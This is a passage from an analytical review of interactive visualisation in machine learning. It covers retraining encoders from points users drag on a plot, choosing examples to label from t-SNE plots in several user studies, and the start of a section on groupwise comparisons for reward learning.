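where the sum covers only the documents that the user moved. If the user places two articles 1 unit apart and their representations are 3 units apart, the pair adds 4 to the loss. Only distances count, so it makes no difference which corner of the screen a group goes in.

Bian and North tried this on 62 articles about four risk factors for COVID-19: cancer, kidney disease, neurological disorders and smoking. The first plot mixed all four topics. They dragged three articles on each topic into a separate corner and retrained the encoder once. The new plot had four clear groups, and every article was in the right one, including the 50 they had not moved. When they used the same 12 moves only to reweight BERT's original 768 numbers, the topics still overlapped. This is good evidence that the feedback should be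 used to retrain the encoder when the existing features do not fit the task.

The larger test is harder to interpret because it measured accuracy on the same documents the simulated analyst was drawing from. In each of 200 rounds, the analyst picked three documents per class and set the distance between two documents to 0 if they had the same label and to $\sqrt2$ if not. Retraining the encoder brought accuracy close to 90 per cent or above on film reviews, research papers and newsgroup posts. Reweighting stayed below 80 per cent on the reviews and hardly improved accuracy on the other two. For the newsgroup posts, the analyst made 2,400 picks from 2,389 documents, though some will have been picked more than once. The final accuracy therefore partly reflects documents whose labels the encoder had trained on, although the retrained encoder was ahead of reweighting even in the early rounds.

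In *ImageSI*, Lin, Faust and North (2024) applied the idea to pictures of sharks and snakes. The encoder separated the two animals, but the user wanted to separate open mouths from closed ones. They dragged eight pictures with open mouths into one corner and eight with closed mouths into the opposite corner. Reweighting failed to separate the two groups cleanly, while retraining the encoder largely succeeded. The better of two loss functions treated moved pictures as similar if they were placed close together and different if they were placed far apart, ignoring the exact distances. It also kept sharks and snakes apart within each group.

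In this example, the person contributed a distinction between open and closed mouths that was not in any label the system had. But dragging 16 pictures into two corners provides the same information as labelling them "open" and "closed". Dragging provides more information than labelling only if the distances are meaningful, as they might be for pictures of a mouth at various stages of opening. Lin and colleagues also warn that a move that contradicts an earlier one can make the representation worse, because the encoder keeps what it learned from both.

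### What does a language model add?

Two papers from 2026 use a language model to put the user's meaning into words. In the method of Liu, Krokos and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Augmented Semantic Steering of Text Embedding Projection Spaces*, the user groups a few documents on the plot. The language model describes what each group has in common, with short rules for what belongs and what does not. It then decides which other documents fit a group and writes a note on each one that does. The program encodes the note and blends it with the document's original representation:

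$$E'=(1-\alpha)E_{\text{document}}+\alpha E_{\text{note}}.$$

The same 120 product reviews could then form groups by product or by sentiment, depending on the examples. A complaint about a tight shirt would be grouped with other clothing reviews in the first case and with other complaints in the second. Neither arrangement is wrong, so whether a representation needs correcting depends on what the user wants it for.

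Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of the notes mattered by replacing them with random passages of the same length from the same documents. On 112 research papers, using the notes alone raised the silhouette score of four reference topics from about 0.1 to 0.34, while random passages lowered it to about zero.

This method calls the language model once for every document. In *Scalable Semantic Steering of Embedding Projections*, Liu, Krokos and colleagues (2026) call it only once, to describe all the groups. They average the representations of the user's examples, mix that average with the encoded description, and move each document that is similar enough towards the result. They compared versions that used the examples, the description or both on about 5,000 medical articles in four categories.

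| Method | Silhouette on the plot | Neighbours in the same category | Articles matched to the right group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.22 | 78% | – |
| Examples only | 0.34 | 79% | 64% |
| Description only | 0.31 | 78% | 71% |
| Both | 0.37 | 80% | 70% |
| One call per article | 0.35 | 85% | 80% |

The examples alone account for most of the improvement in the silhouette score. Adding the description raised it by another 0.03, which is less than the variation between runs with different examples. The description helped more with matching articles to groups, probably because it covers articles that do not resemble the five examples. Calling the model for every article gave the best matches, but it cost about $32 each time instead of 2.5 cents.

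The description is in plain words, so the user can also use it to check how the program has interpreted a gesture and catch a misunderstanding before it spreads. These scores do not measure that use, and neither paper tested it with users. In both evaluations, a program chose the examples from the true categories.

Neither method retrains the encoder. Blending changes only the representations of documents already in the collection, so a document added later would start with an uncorrected one. Blending also tightens the groups whether or not the matches are right. In the version with both signals, nearly half of each changed representation came from the group's shared target on average, and about a fifth of the matched articles had the wrong group as their best match.

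### SpaceEditing: learning from an image's new neighbours

*SpaceEditing* (Wei, Xia and colleagues, 2022) lets people correct an image classifier by dragging pictures on a plot. The encoder is a pretrained image network, ResNet-18, with two extra layers, the second of which computes 512 numbers for each image. Isomap turns these numbers into the plot. Wei and colleagues also tried PCA, t-SNE and multidimensional scaling, but chose Isomap because they judged that its plot matched the latent space most accurately.

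Each image appears as a thumbnail with a coloured dot for its predicted class, and background shading marks where each class lies. A pink box surrounds every image the network misclassifies. When the user hovers over an image, a line and a circle show roughly where its true class is. The user can drag images one at a time or lasso several, then press a button to retrain the network.

The training signal comes from the image's neighbours before and after the move. Let $m$ be the representation of the moved image. The system finds the $k$ images with the same label that are closest to its new position on the plot. It looks up their representations $p_1,\dots,p_k$ and combines them into a reference point, in which those nearest to $m$ in the latent space count most:

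$$P=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,p_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=\frac{1}{\lVert m-p_i\rVert^2}.$$

A second reference point, $N$, comes in the same way from the $k$ images with other labels that were closest to the old position. (The paper prints both formulas without the division by the sum of the weights.) The loss for the moved image is

$$\max\left(\lVert m-P\rVert^2-\lVert m-N\rVert^2+\delta,\;0\right),$$

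so training pulls the image towards $P$ and away from $N$ until it is closer to $P$ by a margin that $\delta$ sets. This is a form of *triplet loss*, which compares an example with one that it should resemble and one that it should not. The system adds it to the ordinary classification loss, with a weight on each.

To see how it works, imagine a latent space with only one dimension and $k=2$. The moved image is at 0. Its new neighbours of the same class are at 2 and 4, and its old neighbours from other classes are at −1 and −2. The weights for the new neighbours are 1/4 and 1/16, which gives $P=2.4$. The weights for the old ones are 1 and 1/4, which gives $N=-1.2$. With $\delta=1$, the loss is

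$$2.4^2-1.2^2+1=5.32.$$

If training shifts the image to 0.5 and the reference points stay put, the loss falls to $1.9^2-1.7^2+1=1.72$. It reaches zero at 0.74, just past the midpoint between the two references. Beyond that, this part of the loss has no effect, so the image does not have to reach its new neighbours. Without the division, $P$ would be at 0.75 and $N$ at −1.5, the loss would be zero from the start, and the user's move would change nothing.

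Much of what the user does has no effect on the network. $N$ depends on which image the user moved but not on where they put it. $P$ depends on where they put it, but only images with the same label count. A user therefore cannot correct a wrong label by moving the image. Wei and colleagues consider it an advantage that an archaeologist can place a bronze vessel from a transitional period between two ages on the plot, but the loss still pulls that vessel towards the age on its label. The user's knowledge affects training only through which images they move and where in the correct class they put them.

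Eight people tested the system on three data sets of four classes each.

| Images | Number | Users | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancient Chinese bronzes, by age | 800 | 1 archaeologist | 45 minutes |
| Household rubbish, by type | 700 | 1 deep-learning researcher | 25 minutes |
| Heads facing up, down, left or right | 700 | 6 graduate students | 20 minutes |

On all three sets, the network classified images better after retraining with the user's edits than after retraining without them, and the classes had clearer boundaries on the new plot. The sets are small, with about 200 to 250 test images each. At 80 per cent accuracy on 200 images, the standard error is nearly three percentage points. Two of the three sets also had only one user.

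The archaeologist relied most on expert knowledge. He divided the centre of each class into subgroups by features such as shape, then moved the outlying vessels to the subgroups he thought they fitted. After retraining, the classes were ordered by age from left to right. The deep-learning researcher moved misclassified images next to correctly classified ones and drew each class together. His first attempt hardly changed the result, so he moved more images and trained for 12 epochs (passes through the training data) instead of eight, which helped. Most of the students also gathered scattered images into their class or pulled mixed classes apart.

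### HILL: learning from changes to whole classes

The system in *Human in the Latent Loop (HILL)* projects each representation to two numbers using fully connected layers, which compute weighted sums, and freezes these layers after the first epoch. If a dot moves later, the encoder must have changed. A t-SNE or Isomap plot cannot guarantee this. However, the encoder has barely begun to learn after one epoch, so distinctions it learns later may lie in directions the plot does not show.

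HILL also translates the user's moves differently. It does not build the loss around individual images, as SpaceEditing does, but summarises the new arrangement with three measures:

- how far the centre of each class has moved
- how widely each class spreads around its centre
- how far apart the classes are.

These make up a "human" loss, which training minimises together with the classification loss. The researchers balance the two with an adjustable weight, which they set to 0.5, and add a small term to keep the scale of the representation steady. They compare this to knowledge distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one, with the person in the role of the large model.

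Class-level measures leave out most of the detail in what the user does. In a class of 100 dots, dragging one dot by 10 units moves the centre by 0.1, and so does dragging every dot by 0.1. The measure of spread would distinguish these two cases, but it would not show which dot the user had moved. So when a user corrects one misplaced picture, the model gets very little information about that picture.

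Fourteen people with widely varying experience of machine learning used the tool on two data sets. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, and PAMAP2 contains wearable-sensor recordings of human activities in 13 classes. Both models had already trained for 25 epochs. The participants could rearrange the dots then and again after 30, 35 and 40 epochs, and they saw the new accuracy each time. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by 1.6 percentage points over ordinary training, to 87.3 per cent, and on PAMAP2 by about 2.2 points, to 75 per cent. These figures appear to describe the best runs, but even the worst runs did better than ordinary training. The first rearrangement had the largest effect.

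Nobody told the participants what to do, and their strategies varied. Most pulled dots towards the centre of their class, and many moved whole classes further apart. Some moved classes they considered related closer together, placing animals on one side and vehicles on the other. Some left a class alone if it already looked compact. A few reversed their strategy when it did not work, and one such reversal produced the worst PAMAP2 run. Participants whose changes improved the model tended to say that they understood the plot.

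### Would an automatic rule do as well?

Both studies credit the improvement to human knowledge or intuition, but both tools showed users much of the answer. In SpaceEditing, a user could correct every error without looking at the pictures, by dragging each image in a pink box along the line to the circle. HILL put a black border around each misclassified dot and a coloured cross at the centre of each class, so a user could drag the bordered dots to the right crosses. Each program already had all the information needed to make these moves automatically. Another option was to skip the plot and add a loss that tightens each class and separates it from the others, as triplet losses based on class labels did before either tool existed.

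The improvement over ordinary training therefore has two parts:

$$\text{person}-\text{ordinary}=(\text{automatic}-\text{ordinary})+(\text{person}-\text{automatic}).$$

Only the second part measures what the person contributes. Neither study ran the automatic version. Both compared the edited model only with ordinary training, which has neither the extra loss nor the person, so their results don't show how much of the 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 came from each.

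HILL's results suggest that the first part is substantial. The improvement is probably not just luck. The single ordinary run came last out of 15 on both data sets, which would happen only about one time in 15 on each if the edits made no difference. But the participants used different strategies, some the opposite of others, and all of them still beat ordinary training. The most likely explanation is something their runs had in common, and all of them trained with the extra loss. The moves did have some effect, though, because one participant's accuracy fluctuated after a change of strategy.

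The size of the improvement is less certain. Participants saw the validation accuracy after each round and could adapt to it, and the paper reports results on the same validation data. Picking the best run also exaggerates the effect. If runs differ by chance with a standard deviation of half a point, the best of 14 will be about 0.85 points above the average.

Bian and North's simulated analyst is close to the missing automatic rule because it computed every move from class labels. It rearranged the representation effectively, which shows that such a rule can work without a person. No human analyst did the same task, so we can't tell whether the rule works as well as a person.

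The archaeologist's case is the best argument for manual editing, because his edits may have taught the network something that no automatic rule could have. His subgroups were not in the labels, and a loss that only tightens each class would pull vessels of different shapes together. To compare his edits with an automatic rule, one could start both from the same network, allow the same number of moves and training time, and repeat each condition several times. A second test could move the same images he did, but each to a random place within its correct class. If accuracy stayed the same, his knowledge of shape and decoration would not have contributed to it.

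### The users' own categories

The paper on HILL reports that participants sometimes moved points to fit their own view of the data rather than to help the model generalise. One participant sorted animals from vehicles and wanted to "get the airplane away from the bird", presumably because both appear against the sky. The paper still concludes that the edits improved the model without causing overfitting, since accuracy also rose on images outside the training set.

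Both statements can be true, because overall accuracy is a poor test for this kind of bias. Suppose a model misclassifies 100 pictures of cats, 50 as dogs and 50 as trucks. A user moves the animals together and the vehicles far away, and the model now misclassifies 90 of the cats as dogs and 10 as trucks. Accuracy is the same, but the errors now follow the user's categories. For some purposes this is an improvement, since confusing a cat with a dog may be less serious than confusing it with a truck, but it is worse for a system that has to tell similar animals apart.

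The validation pictures also come from the same collection as the training pictures. If a user's arrangement led the model to rely on blue sky to recognise aeroplanes, that cue would help on both sets and fail only on aeroplanes photographed indoors. The results therefore support only the claim that the edits did not reduce accuracy on similar data. To test for the users' biases, one could compare which classes each participant's model confuses and try the models on pictures from another source.

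The questionnaire does not settle the matter either. Participants rated the statement "The system biased me" only 23 out of 100 on average, but it concerns the tool's influence on the person, while the risk described in the paper is that the person biases the model. The researchers argue that their method limits this risk because the user's moves enter only through the loss, where the classification loss can counteract them. This is plausible, but the study kept the balance between the two at 0.5 for its main results and did not show how much bias would reach the model at other settings.

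## Does choosing examples from a plot give better training data?

Even when nobody moves a dot, a plot may improve a model by helping people choose which examples to label. A classifier trained on 100 well-chosen examples can be more accurate than one trained on 100 poorly chosen ones, and someone who can see the layout of the data may choose well. Studies with human participants have had mixed results. In some, choosing from a t-SNE plot produced more accurate classifiers than active learning. In others, people choosing from a plot did worse than random selection or than people using a different display.

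### Ten ways of choosing a dot

Bernard, Hutter and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing visual-interactive labeling with active learning*, had people pick dots from a scatterplot and label them, then compared the resulting classifiers with ones trained on examples picked by active learning. People could do better than active learning, provided the projection separated the classes well. They also did better when the display showed the classifier's current state, for instance by outlining each predicted class.

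The researchers watched how people chose examples, interviewed them afterwards, and identified ten strategies. Bernard, Zeppelzauer and colleagues (2018) turned each strategy into an algorithm in a follow-up paper, *Towards User-Centered Active Learning Algorithms*.

| Strategy | What the user labels first |
|---|---|
| Equal Spread | Points far from anything already labelled |
| Dense Areas First | Points in crowded areas |
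| Centroids First | Points at the centres of groups |
| Cluster Borders First | Points at the edges of groups |
| Outliers First | Isolated points |
| Ideal Labels First | Inputs that look most typical of a class |
| Class Borders Refinement | Points where the predicted classes mix |
| Class Outlier Labelling | Points far from the centre of their predicted class |
| Class Distribution Minimisation | Points whose labels may shrink the area a class covers |
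| Class Intersection Minimisation | Points where the areas of two classes overlap |

The first six strategies depend only on the data. The last four also need a classifier's predictions, so they cannot work properly until the user has labelled some examples.

Equal Spread is the simplest to write down. If $L$ is the set of labelled points, the next point is

$$x^*=\arg\max_{x\notin L}\;\min_{t\in L}\,d(x,t),$$

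the one whose nearest labelled point is farthest away. Suppose the labelled points lie at 0 and 10 on a line, and the candidates at 2, 5 and 9. Their distances to the nearest labelled point are 2, 5 and 1, so the algorithm picks the candidate at 5. Dense Areas First gives half the weight to this distance and half to how crowded the area is, which steers it towards crowded areas without labels.

Bernard and colleagues let each algorithm choose 50 examples, one at a time, and gave each example its true label. They repeated this 50 times on four data sets and compared the results with those of seven active-learning rules. On handwritten digits, Centroids First, Dense Areas First and Ideal Labels First were well ahead at the start, and active learning overtook them at about the 35th label. Active learning overtook the best data-based strategy at the 14th label on recordings of men's and women's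 voices, and at the 5th label on measurements of irises.

The early lead comes from active learning's cold start. After three labels, a classifier has seen at most three of the ten digits. Uncertainty sampling then selects images that are hard to place among those three, though an image of an unseen digit would probably be more useful. Someone who labels the centre of one group after another finds new digits much sooner. Drawing at random from ten equally common digits takes about 29 labels on average to find all ten, while Ideal Labels First took 11, partly because the algorithm had a typical example of each digit to compare with. A person may also know what a 7 looks like, but still has to find one among the dots.

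The same strategies failed on credit card payments, of which only 492 out of 284,807 were fraudulent. Bernard and colleagues suspect that the algorithms picked nearly all their examples from the legitimate payments, since these make up almost every dense area. Choosing outliers did not help much either. In most of the tests, strategies that began with outliers or the edges of groups did worse than random choice in the early phase. An isolated dot may be worth opening to see how the model handles unusual inputs, but it tends to be a poor choice for a first label.

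These simulations measured distances in the original data rather than on a plot, so projection errors could not affect the results. Each algorithm also followed one rule throughout, whereas Bernard and colleagues think people often switch between several. Bernard and colleagues concluded that no single strategy could replace a real user.

### Thirty choices from a small plot

*Interactive Visual Labelling versus Active Learning* (Chegini, Bernard and colleagues, 2020) tested choices made by real people using mVis, a tool that can show the same data in several ways. Nine people who knew machine learning took part, after the researchers dropped a tenth participant because of technical problems. One data set had 200 images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7. The other had 192 countries, described by ten figures such as life expectancy and access to electricity, and sorted into four income classes.

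Each participant chose 30 examples from each data set, one at a time, in each of three displays. The displays were a t-SNE plot, a grid of scatterplots with one for each pair of attributes, and a parallel coordinates plot, which draws each example as a line crossing one vertical axis per attribute. After every choice, the program showed the true label, which the participant only had to confirm, and then retrained the classifier. The study therefore measured how well people choose examples, without the effect of labelling errors.

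Choosing examples from the t-SNE plot gave the most accurate classifiers on both data sets. Choosing from any of the three displays also worked better than active learning. The lead over active learning was clear from about the tenth label with the countries, but was shrinking by the end with the digits.

Active learning was a weak baseline here. The researchers averaged three rules, all forms of uncertainty sampling, and over these 30 labels the average was often less accurate than random choice. People's better results against this baseline show that they avoided the cold start, which a program can also do by choosing at random. The paper reports no significance tests for the differences in accuracy, and each participant worked through the same examples three times, though in varying orders.

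Participants mostly started with the centres of distinct groups. Later they looked for dots that seemed to be in the wrong place, such as a dot whose predicted colour differed from those around it. However, they tended to assume that a dot close to a group belonged to it, so they did not select it. This is risky on a plot with false neighbours, because if the classifier gives a false neighbour the same class as the dots around it, the user has no reason to open it.

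### Letting an algorithm choose the region

An algorithm can also choose the region of the plot for a person to label. Limberg, Krieger and colleagues tested this in *Active Learning for Image Recognition using a Visualization-Based User Interface* with 31 people, most of them students. The participants labelled photographs of seven objects that are easy to confuse: onions, oranges, potatoes, red apples, yellow apples, tomatoes and a red ball. A network trained on everyday photographs had turned each picture into 4,096 numbers, and t-SNE had reduced these to two coordinates for the plot.

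The program slides a square window across the plot, a quarter of the plot's width and overlapping its previous position by half, which gives 49 positions. At each position it adds up the classifier's doubt about the unlabelled images inside:

$$r(v)=\sum_{u\in v}\bigl(1-c(u)\bigr),$$

where $c(u)$ is the classifier's confidence in its best guess for image $u$. (The paper divides every score by the same number, which does not change their order.) A window with 100 images at a confidence of 0.8 scores 20, and one with 10 images at 0.2 scores 8. The program therefore prefers the crowded window, although each image in it is less doubtful. It enlarges the winning window to fill the screen, and the user draws rectangles around similar pictures and names them.

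Each participant spent five minutes with each of four methods: this one, uncertainty sampling, query by committee (which picks images that several classifiers disagree about) and random choice. With the last three, participants saw one image at a time, with a menu of class names. The order of the methods varied between participants.

People labelled significantly more images on the plot, as expected, since one rectangle can cover many. For the first part of the five minutes, though, their classifiers were less accurate than those from the other methods. A window covers one small area of the data in depth, while the other methods soon bring up examples of every class. By the end, the plot gave the highest average accuracy, 4.8 per cent higher than uncertainty sampling, the next best method. That difference was not statistically significant, but the differences from query by committee and random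 choice were.

Labels given using the plot were also about 4 per cent more accurate than those given with random choice, the next best method, and significantly more accurate than those given with any of the other three methods. Limberg and colleagues suggest that people judge a picture better when they see it next to similar ones. The task was hard. Across all four methods, participants labelled only 66 per cent of the tomatoes correctly and called 19 per cent red balls.

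The images may also have been easier to label. Participants could skip any picture, and a window contains many clear cases as well as doubtful ones. Uncertainty sampling and query by committee pick the images that are hardest for the classifier, and these may be hard for people too. That would explain why people made fewer mistakes on random images than on the ones those two rules picked.

The study tested the region, the batch labelling and the neighbouring pictures only in combination, so its results don't show how much each contributed. It also provides little evidence about whether people choose well, because the algorithm chose the region. A more informative comparison would use the same labelling screen for all the methods, for instance by showing 100 uncertain images at once, arranged by similarity.

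### When the classes overlap on the plot

Two classes can be so mixed on the plot that no loop would contain only one of them. *cVIL* (Matt, Zeppelzauer and Waldner, 2024) presents a display without a scatterplot for such data and compares it with a t-SNE plot. *Scalable Class-Centric Visual Interactive Labeling* (2025) reports the same study again and develops the display further.

Instead of asking which class an image belongs to, the user works through the images that the classifier has assigned to one class and looks for the ones that do not fit. For each class, the display draws a curve showing how many images the classifier is more or less sure about. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities of the two likeliest classes, the uncertainty is

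$$1-(p_1-p_2).$$

An image whose top two probabilities are 0.5 and 0.3 has an uncertainty of 0.8, and one with 0.95 and 0.05 has an uncertainty of 0.1. The user can select a stretch of the curve, check the most uncertain images and, if their predicted labels are all correct, label the whole selection with one click. If the classifier's confidence is a good guide, the predicted labels of the images the user has not seen are even more likely to be correct.

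Sixteen people with a background in computer science each used both displays. They used one to label 2,000 photographs of celebrities with or without glasses, and the other to label 2,000 of celebrities with black or grey hair. The researchers varied the order and which set went with which display. In the plot condition, each dot's colour showed its predicted class, and participants could label single images or lasso a group. In both conditions, participants retrained the classifier whenever they liked and stopped when they believed that all 2,000 labels, their own and the classifier's, were right.

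| | t-SNE plot | Class-by-class display |
|---|---|---|
| Median accuracy of the final labels | 96.05% | 98.4% |
| Median time | 18.5 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Average number of batch labels | 315 | 600 |

All 15 participants in the table were more accurate with the class-by-class display. At the median accuracies, 2,000 photographs would have 79 wrong labels with the plot and 32 with the class-by-class display. The difference in accuracy was significant ($p<0.001$), but the differences in time ($p=0.07$) and in the number of batch labels ($p=0.14$) were not significant. Participants found the two displays about equally demanding. Thirteen of the 16 preferred the class-by-class display, though four said that the plot was easier to understand and more fun.

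The researchers excluded the sixteenth participant, who had picked the wrong class for a batch in the class-by-class display and so ruined the accuracy of the labels. Matt and colleagues write that this could have happened with either display. The 2025 paper calls the incident unrepresentative, because the full version of the tool makes the user choose a class first. Still, excluding a failure that occurred with the new display favours that display. The main result would probably hold anyway. Even if this participant were counted as a win for the plot, the class-by-class display would still win 15 times out of 16, which would happen by chance in only about one in 2,000 studies. But the exclusion hides how much a single mistake can reduce the accuracy of the labels when one click labels hundreds of images.

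It is less clear why the plot did worse. The classes overlapped heavily on it, which fits the condition that Bernard, Hutter and colleagues found. But unlike the plot, the class-by-class display also showed how certain the classifier was about each image, which participants said made labelling easier. Marking the uncertain images on the t-SNE plot might have narrowed the gap.

In the master's thesis *VILOD*, Holm (2025) built a plot for labelling objects in pictures. It combines t-SNE with a heatmap of the model's uncertainty and suggestions from active learning. Holm tried three strategies: exploring the structure of the data, following the uncertainty, and balancing all the cues. The balanced strategy produced the best final model, ahead of automatic uncertainty sampling. The comparison used worked use cases of five rounds each rather than a study with participants, so the result may depend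 on who did the labelling and on chance.

The class-by-class display later gained a scatterplot. In the 2025 version, the user picks a class and the plot shows only the images that may belong to it, which removes much of the clutter. In a demonstration with 6,198 images in 100 classes, this version helped to label almost 90 per cent of the images, and about 96 per cent of the batch labels were correct. The approach failed for the most difficult classes. For example, only one of the 22 images selected as butterflies was a butterfly.

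### Twelve annotators and a plot too large to cover

*Evaluating Interactive 2D Visualization as a Sample Selection Strategy* (Vaaras, Airaksinen and Räsänen, 2026) compared choosing examples from a plot with two methods that do not need a trained classifier and so have no cold start. Twelve annotators took part, six for each of two medical data sets. In each group, three had labelled that kind of data before, and the researchers call them experts.

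One data set had almost 77,000 clips, each about 2.3 seconds long, of 41 infants wearing suits with motion sensors. Annotators watched the video and labelled the infant's posture in one task and the movement in another. The other data set had about 101,000 short pieces of speech recorded near premature babies in a hospital. The tasks were to judge whether the speech sounded negative, neutral or positive, and whether its emotional arousal was high or low.

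Every annotator used all three methods for both tasks, labelling one example at a time. In random selection and *farthest-first traversal*, the program picked the examples. Farthest-first traversal always picked the example farthest from anything already labelled, which is the same rule as Equal Spread in Bernard and colleagues' list, applied in the latent space. With the plot, annotators saw a dot for every example, could switch between t-SNE, PCA and UMAP, and were free to label any example they chose. They gave 360 labels per task and method for the infant data and 400 for the speech data, which is about half a per cent of the data or less.

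In the study by Vaaras and colleagues, some annotators stayed in a few regions of the plot, so they labelled few or no examples of some categories. The researchers had expected people to use the plot to concentrate on the boundaries between classes, where labels help the classifier most.

This mattered a great deal when the researchers trained a separate model on each annotator's labels. For the infants, farthest-first traversal gave the best models, random selection came second and choosing from the plot came last by a large margin, especially for posture. The scoring penalised missing categories heavily because it gave every class equal weight. It averaged the classes' F1 scores, which combine the share of a class's examples that the model finds with how often it is right when it predicts that class. A model that has never seen one of the six postures scores 0 for it, so its average cannot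 exceed 83 per cent, even with perfect scores on the other five.

The speech tasks gave a different result. With experts, the plot did much better than both other methods, and with non-experts all three were about equal. Each task had only two classes, so an annotator was unlikely to miss one altogether. The test set had only 345 pieces of speech, so a measured accuracy of 70 per cent would have a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points.

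When Vaaras and colleagues pooled the labels of three or six annotators, the plot gave the best results overall on both data sets. On the infant data, farthest-first traversal was ahead with up to 200 labels per annotator, and the plot overtook it at 250. The plot's advantage was clearest for movement. For posture, all three methods gave similar results from 150 labels onwards. Pooling helped the plot most because annotators had explored different regions, so one person's labels covered areas another had missed.

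The plot also helped annotators find rare movements. Random selection produced about the same mixture as the data, with few of the rare kinds. Farthest-first traversal found more, but it picked many rolls, because an unusual signal is not necessarily a useful example. The annotators' choices from the plot covered the rare movements more evenly. In the speech data, they found the most examples of negative emotion, the rarest category. Finding these examples could not directly improve the scores, because the models treated negative and neutral speech as one class.

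### Which method is the safest?

An average can hide the fact that a method sometimes fails badly. Vaaras and colleagues therefore ranked the methods from 1 (best) to 3 on three kinds of risk:

- that a model's score falls below 90 per cent of the best score in the same setting
- that the labels include less than half of the rarest class's normal share
- that annotators end up with very different mixtures of labels.

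For the last of these they used the Hellinger distance. If one annotator gives a share $p_i$ of their labels to category $i$ and another gives $q_i$, it is

$$H(p,q)=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{\sum_i\left(\sqrt{p_i}-\sqrt{q_i}\right)^2}.$$

Two annotators with the same mixture have a distance of 0, and two with no category in common have a distance of 1. If one labels half the clips "still" and half "roll" and the other labels all of them "still", the distance is 0.54.

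The researchers added up the ranks over both tasks and over groups of one, two, three and six annotators. Plots had the highest total, but separate totals for the two data sets are more useful.

| Data | Random | Farthest-first | Plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infants | 45 | 46 | 74 |
| Speech | 60 | 64 | 52 |
| Both | 105 | 110 | 126 |

The plot's extra risk comes entirely from the infant data. For speech, the plot was the safest of the three methods, mainly because of the experts' results. The scores also depended on the number of annotators. For infants, the plot scored 13 with one expert and 10 with three, while the other two methods scored 7 in both cases.

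These totals are rough. Ranks do not measure the size of a difference, so a narrow loss counts as much as a large one. The same 12 people also appear in several of the groups, so the 14 settings behind the totals are not independent tests. A varied mixture of labels counts as a risk even when the labels are pooled, although in that case the variety seems to be what made the plot useful.

### Why do the studies disagree?

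The studies set people quite different tasks.

| Study | Dots the user could see | Classes | Labels per person | Several at once? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chegini and colleagues | about 200 | 4 | 30 | no |
| Limberg and colleagues | about 100 at a time | 7 | as many as possible in 5 minutes | yes |
| Matt and colleagues | 2,000 | 2 | no limit | yes |
| Vaaras and colleagues | 77,000 or 101,000 | 2 to 7 | 360 or 400 | no |

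Class separation explains part of the disagreement. Choosing examples from the plot worked well for four digits, which formed distinct groups, and less well for hair colours and glasses, which did not. But Chegini and colleagues found that people also beat active learning on the income classes of countries, and for longer than on the digits, even though the income classes were less distinct on the plot.

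The number of labels matters relative to the number of dots on the plot. With 30 labels for 200 dots, a person can label about one dot in seven and visit every group. With 360 labels for 77,000 dots, they can label only about one in 213. Someone who finishes one region before starting the next will then run out of labels before covering the whole plot, and is more likely to miss a category when there are more of them.

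The result also depends on the method people are compared with, which explains why two studies seem to disagree about timing. In Bernard and colleagues' simulations, strategies copied from people did best at the start and lost their lead later. In Vaaras and colleagues' study, people using the plot did worst at the start and improved later. The simulations compared the strategies with active learning, which starts badly, while Vaaras and colleagues compared the plot with methods that are useful from the first label. A person using a plot may well beat uncertainty sampling over the first 30 labels and still do worse than a program that spreads its choices evenly.

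Pooling several annotators' labels makes up for the gaps that each of them leaves, but it also increases the number of labels. Three people who each label 360 clips produce 1,080 labels, and one person labelling that many clips might also have reached the remaining regions. The study did not test this, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from having different people and how much from having more labels.

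Batch labelling is the plot's most obvious advantage, but two of the four studies excluded it, reasonably, to compare how well people choose examples. Their results therefore don't measure the time a user could save by labelling a whole group. When Limberg and colleagues allowed batches, people produced many more labels and better classifiers by the end. But in the study by Matt and colleagues, accuracy hardly depended on how many labels people gave in batches. With the class-by-class display, about 100 individual labels gave the same accuracy as 600 on the plot. One reason may be that the program gave each batch label only a tenth of the weight of an individual one in training. Another is that people tend to label a batch when the classifier already has it right, so the classifier learns little from it.

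For one annotator with a few hundred labels and many unequal classes, the evidence favours farthest-first traversal. The case for the plot is stronger when several people can pool their labels, when there are only two or three classes, or when rare examples matter. Vaaras and colleagues think that many of the failures came from giving annotators complete freedom. They suggest marking unexplored regions or telling annotators to cover the whole plot. They noticed that annotators with machine learning experience already tended to cover it, while others often stayed with one projection. Nobody has yet tested whether such instructions would let a single annotator match farthest-first traversal.

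### What simulated annotators cannot show

Most research on choosing examples uses simulated annotators, because they cost nothing and can repeat an experiment hundreds of times. They are useful for comparing selection rules under identical conditions and for finding how well a method could work at best. But several of the results above would not have appeared in a simulation.

A simulated annotator usually gives the true label for any example, but in Limberg and colleagues' study, the accuracy of people's labels depended on how the system chose and displayed the images. A method that looks efficient in a simulation because it finds the hardest examples may therefore work less well with people, who mislabel more of those examples.

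Simulations also make batch labelling look better than it is. Matt and colleagues tested it both in simulation and with people. Their simulation sorted the images in each class, starting with those that seemed safest, and labelled them all up to the first one the classifier had got wrong. Stopping at exactly the right place requires knowing the true labels. In the simulation, batch labelling clearly beat active learning on the most complex data set. With real users, who had to judge from a preview of a few images, it made no notable contribution to accuracy. The two tests used different data and partly different measures of which images were safe, so perfect stopping may not explain the whole difference.

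Differences between people are even harder to simulate. Fifty runs of Centroids First differ only by chance, since every run follows the same rule. The annotators in Vaaras and colleagues' study had the same instructions and the same plot, but explored it so differently that some missed whole categories. A simulation could include this variation only if someone had first measured it in real people.

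Simulated annotators also do not get bored. In interviews, the human annotators said the plot made the work more interesting and enjoyable, and three of the nine participants in Chegini and colleagues' study said visual labelling was enjoyable and felt like a game. This could matter to someone with thousands of examples to label, because tired people make mistakes. But sessions in the Chegini study averaged only about 55 minutes, and neither study measured whether people who enjoyed the work labelled more accurately.

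## Does labelling groups on a plot save time when teaching a reward function?

Labelling in groups could save more time in reward learning than in classification, because each answer provides so little information in the usual method. A person watches two short clips of a robot at a time and picks the better one. Teaching a simulated robot to walk forward takes more than 700 such answers, according to *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025). In simulations, ranking groups on a plot cut the annotator's time by a factor of 2.5 on one task and 7 on another. There is much less evidence from real people, and most of it comes from a tool whose designers replaced the plot with a chart.

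### Learning a reward from comparisons

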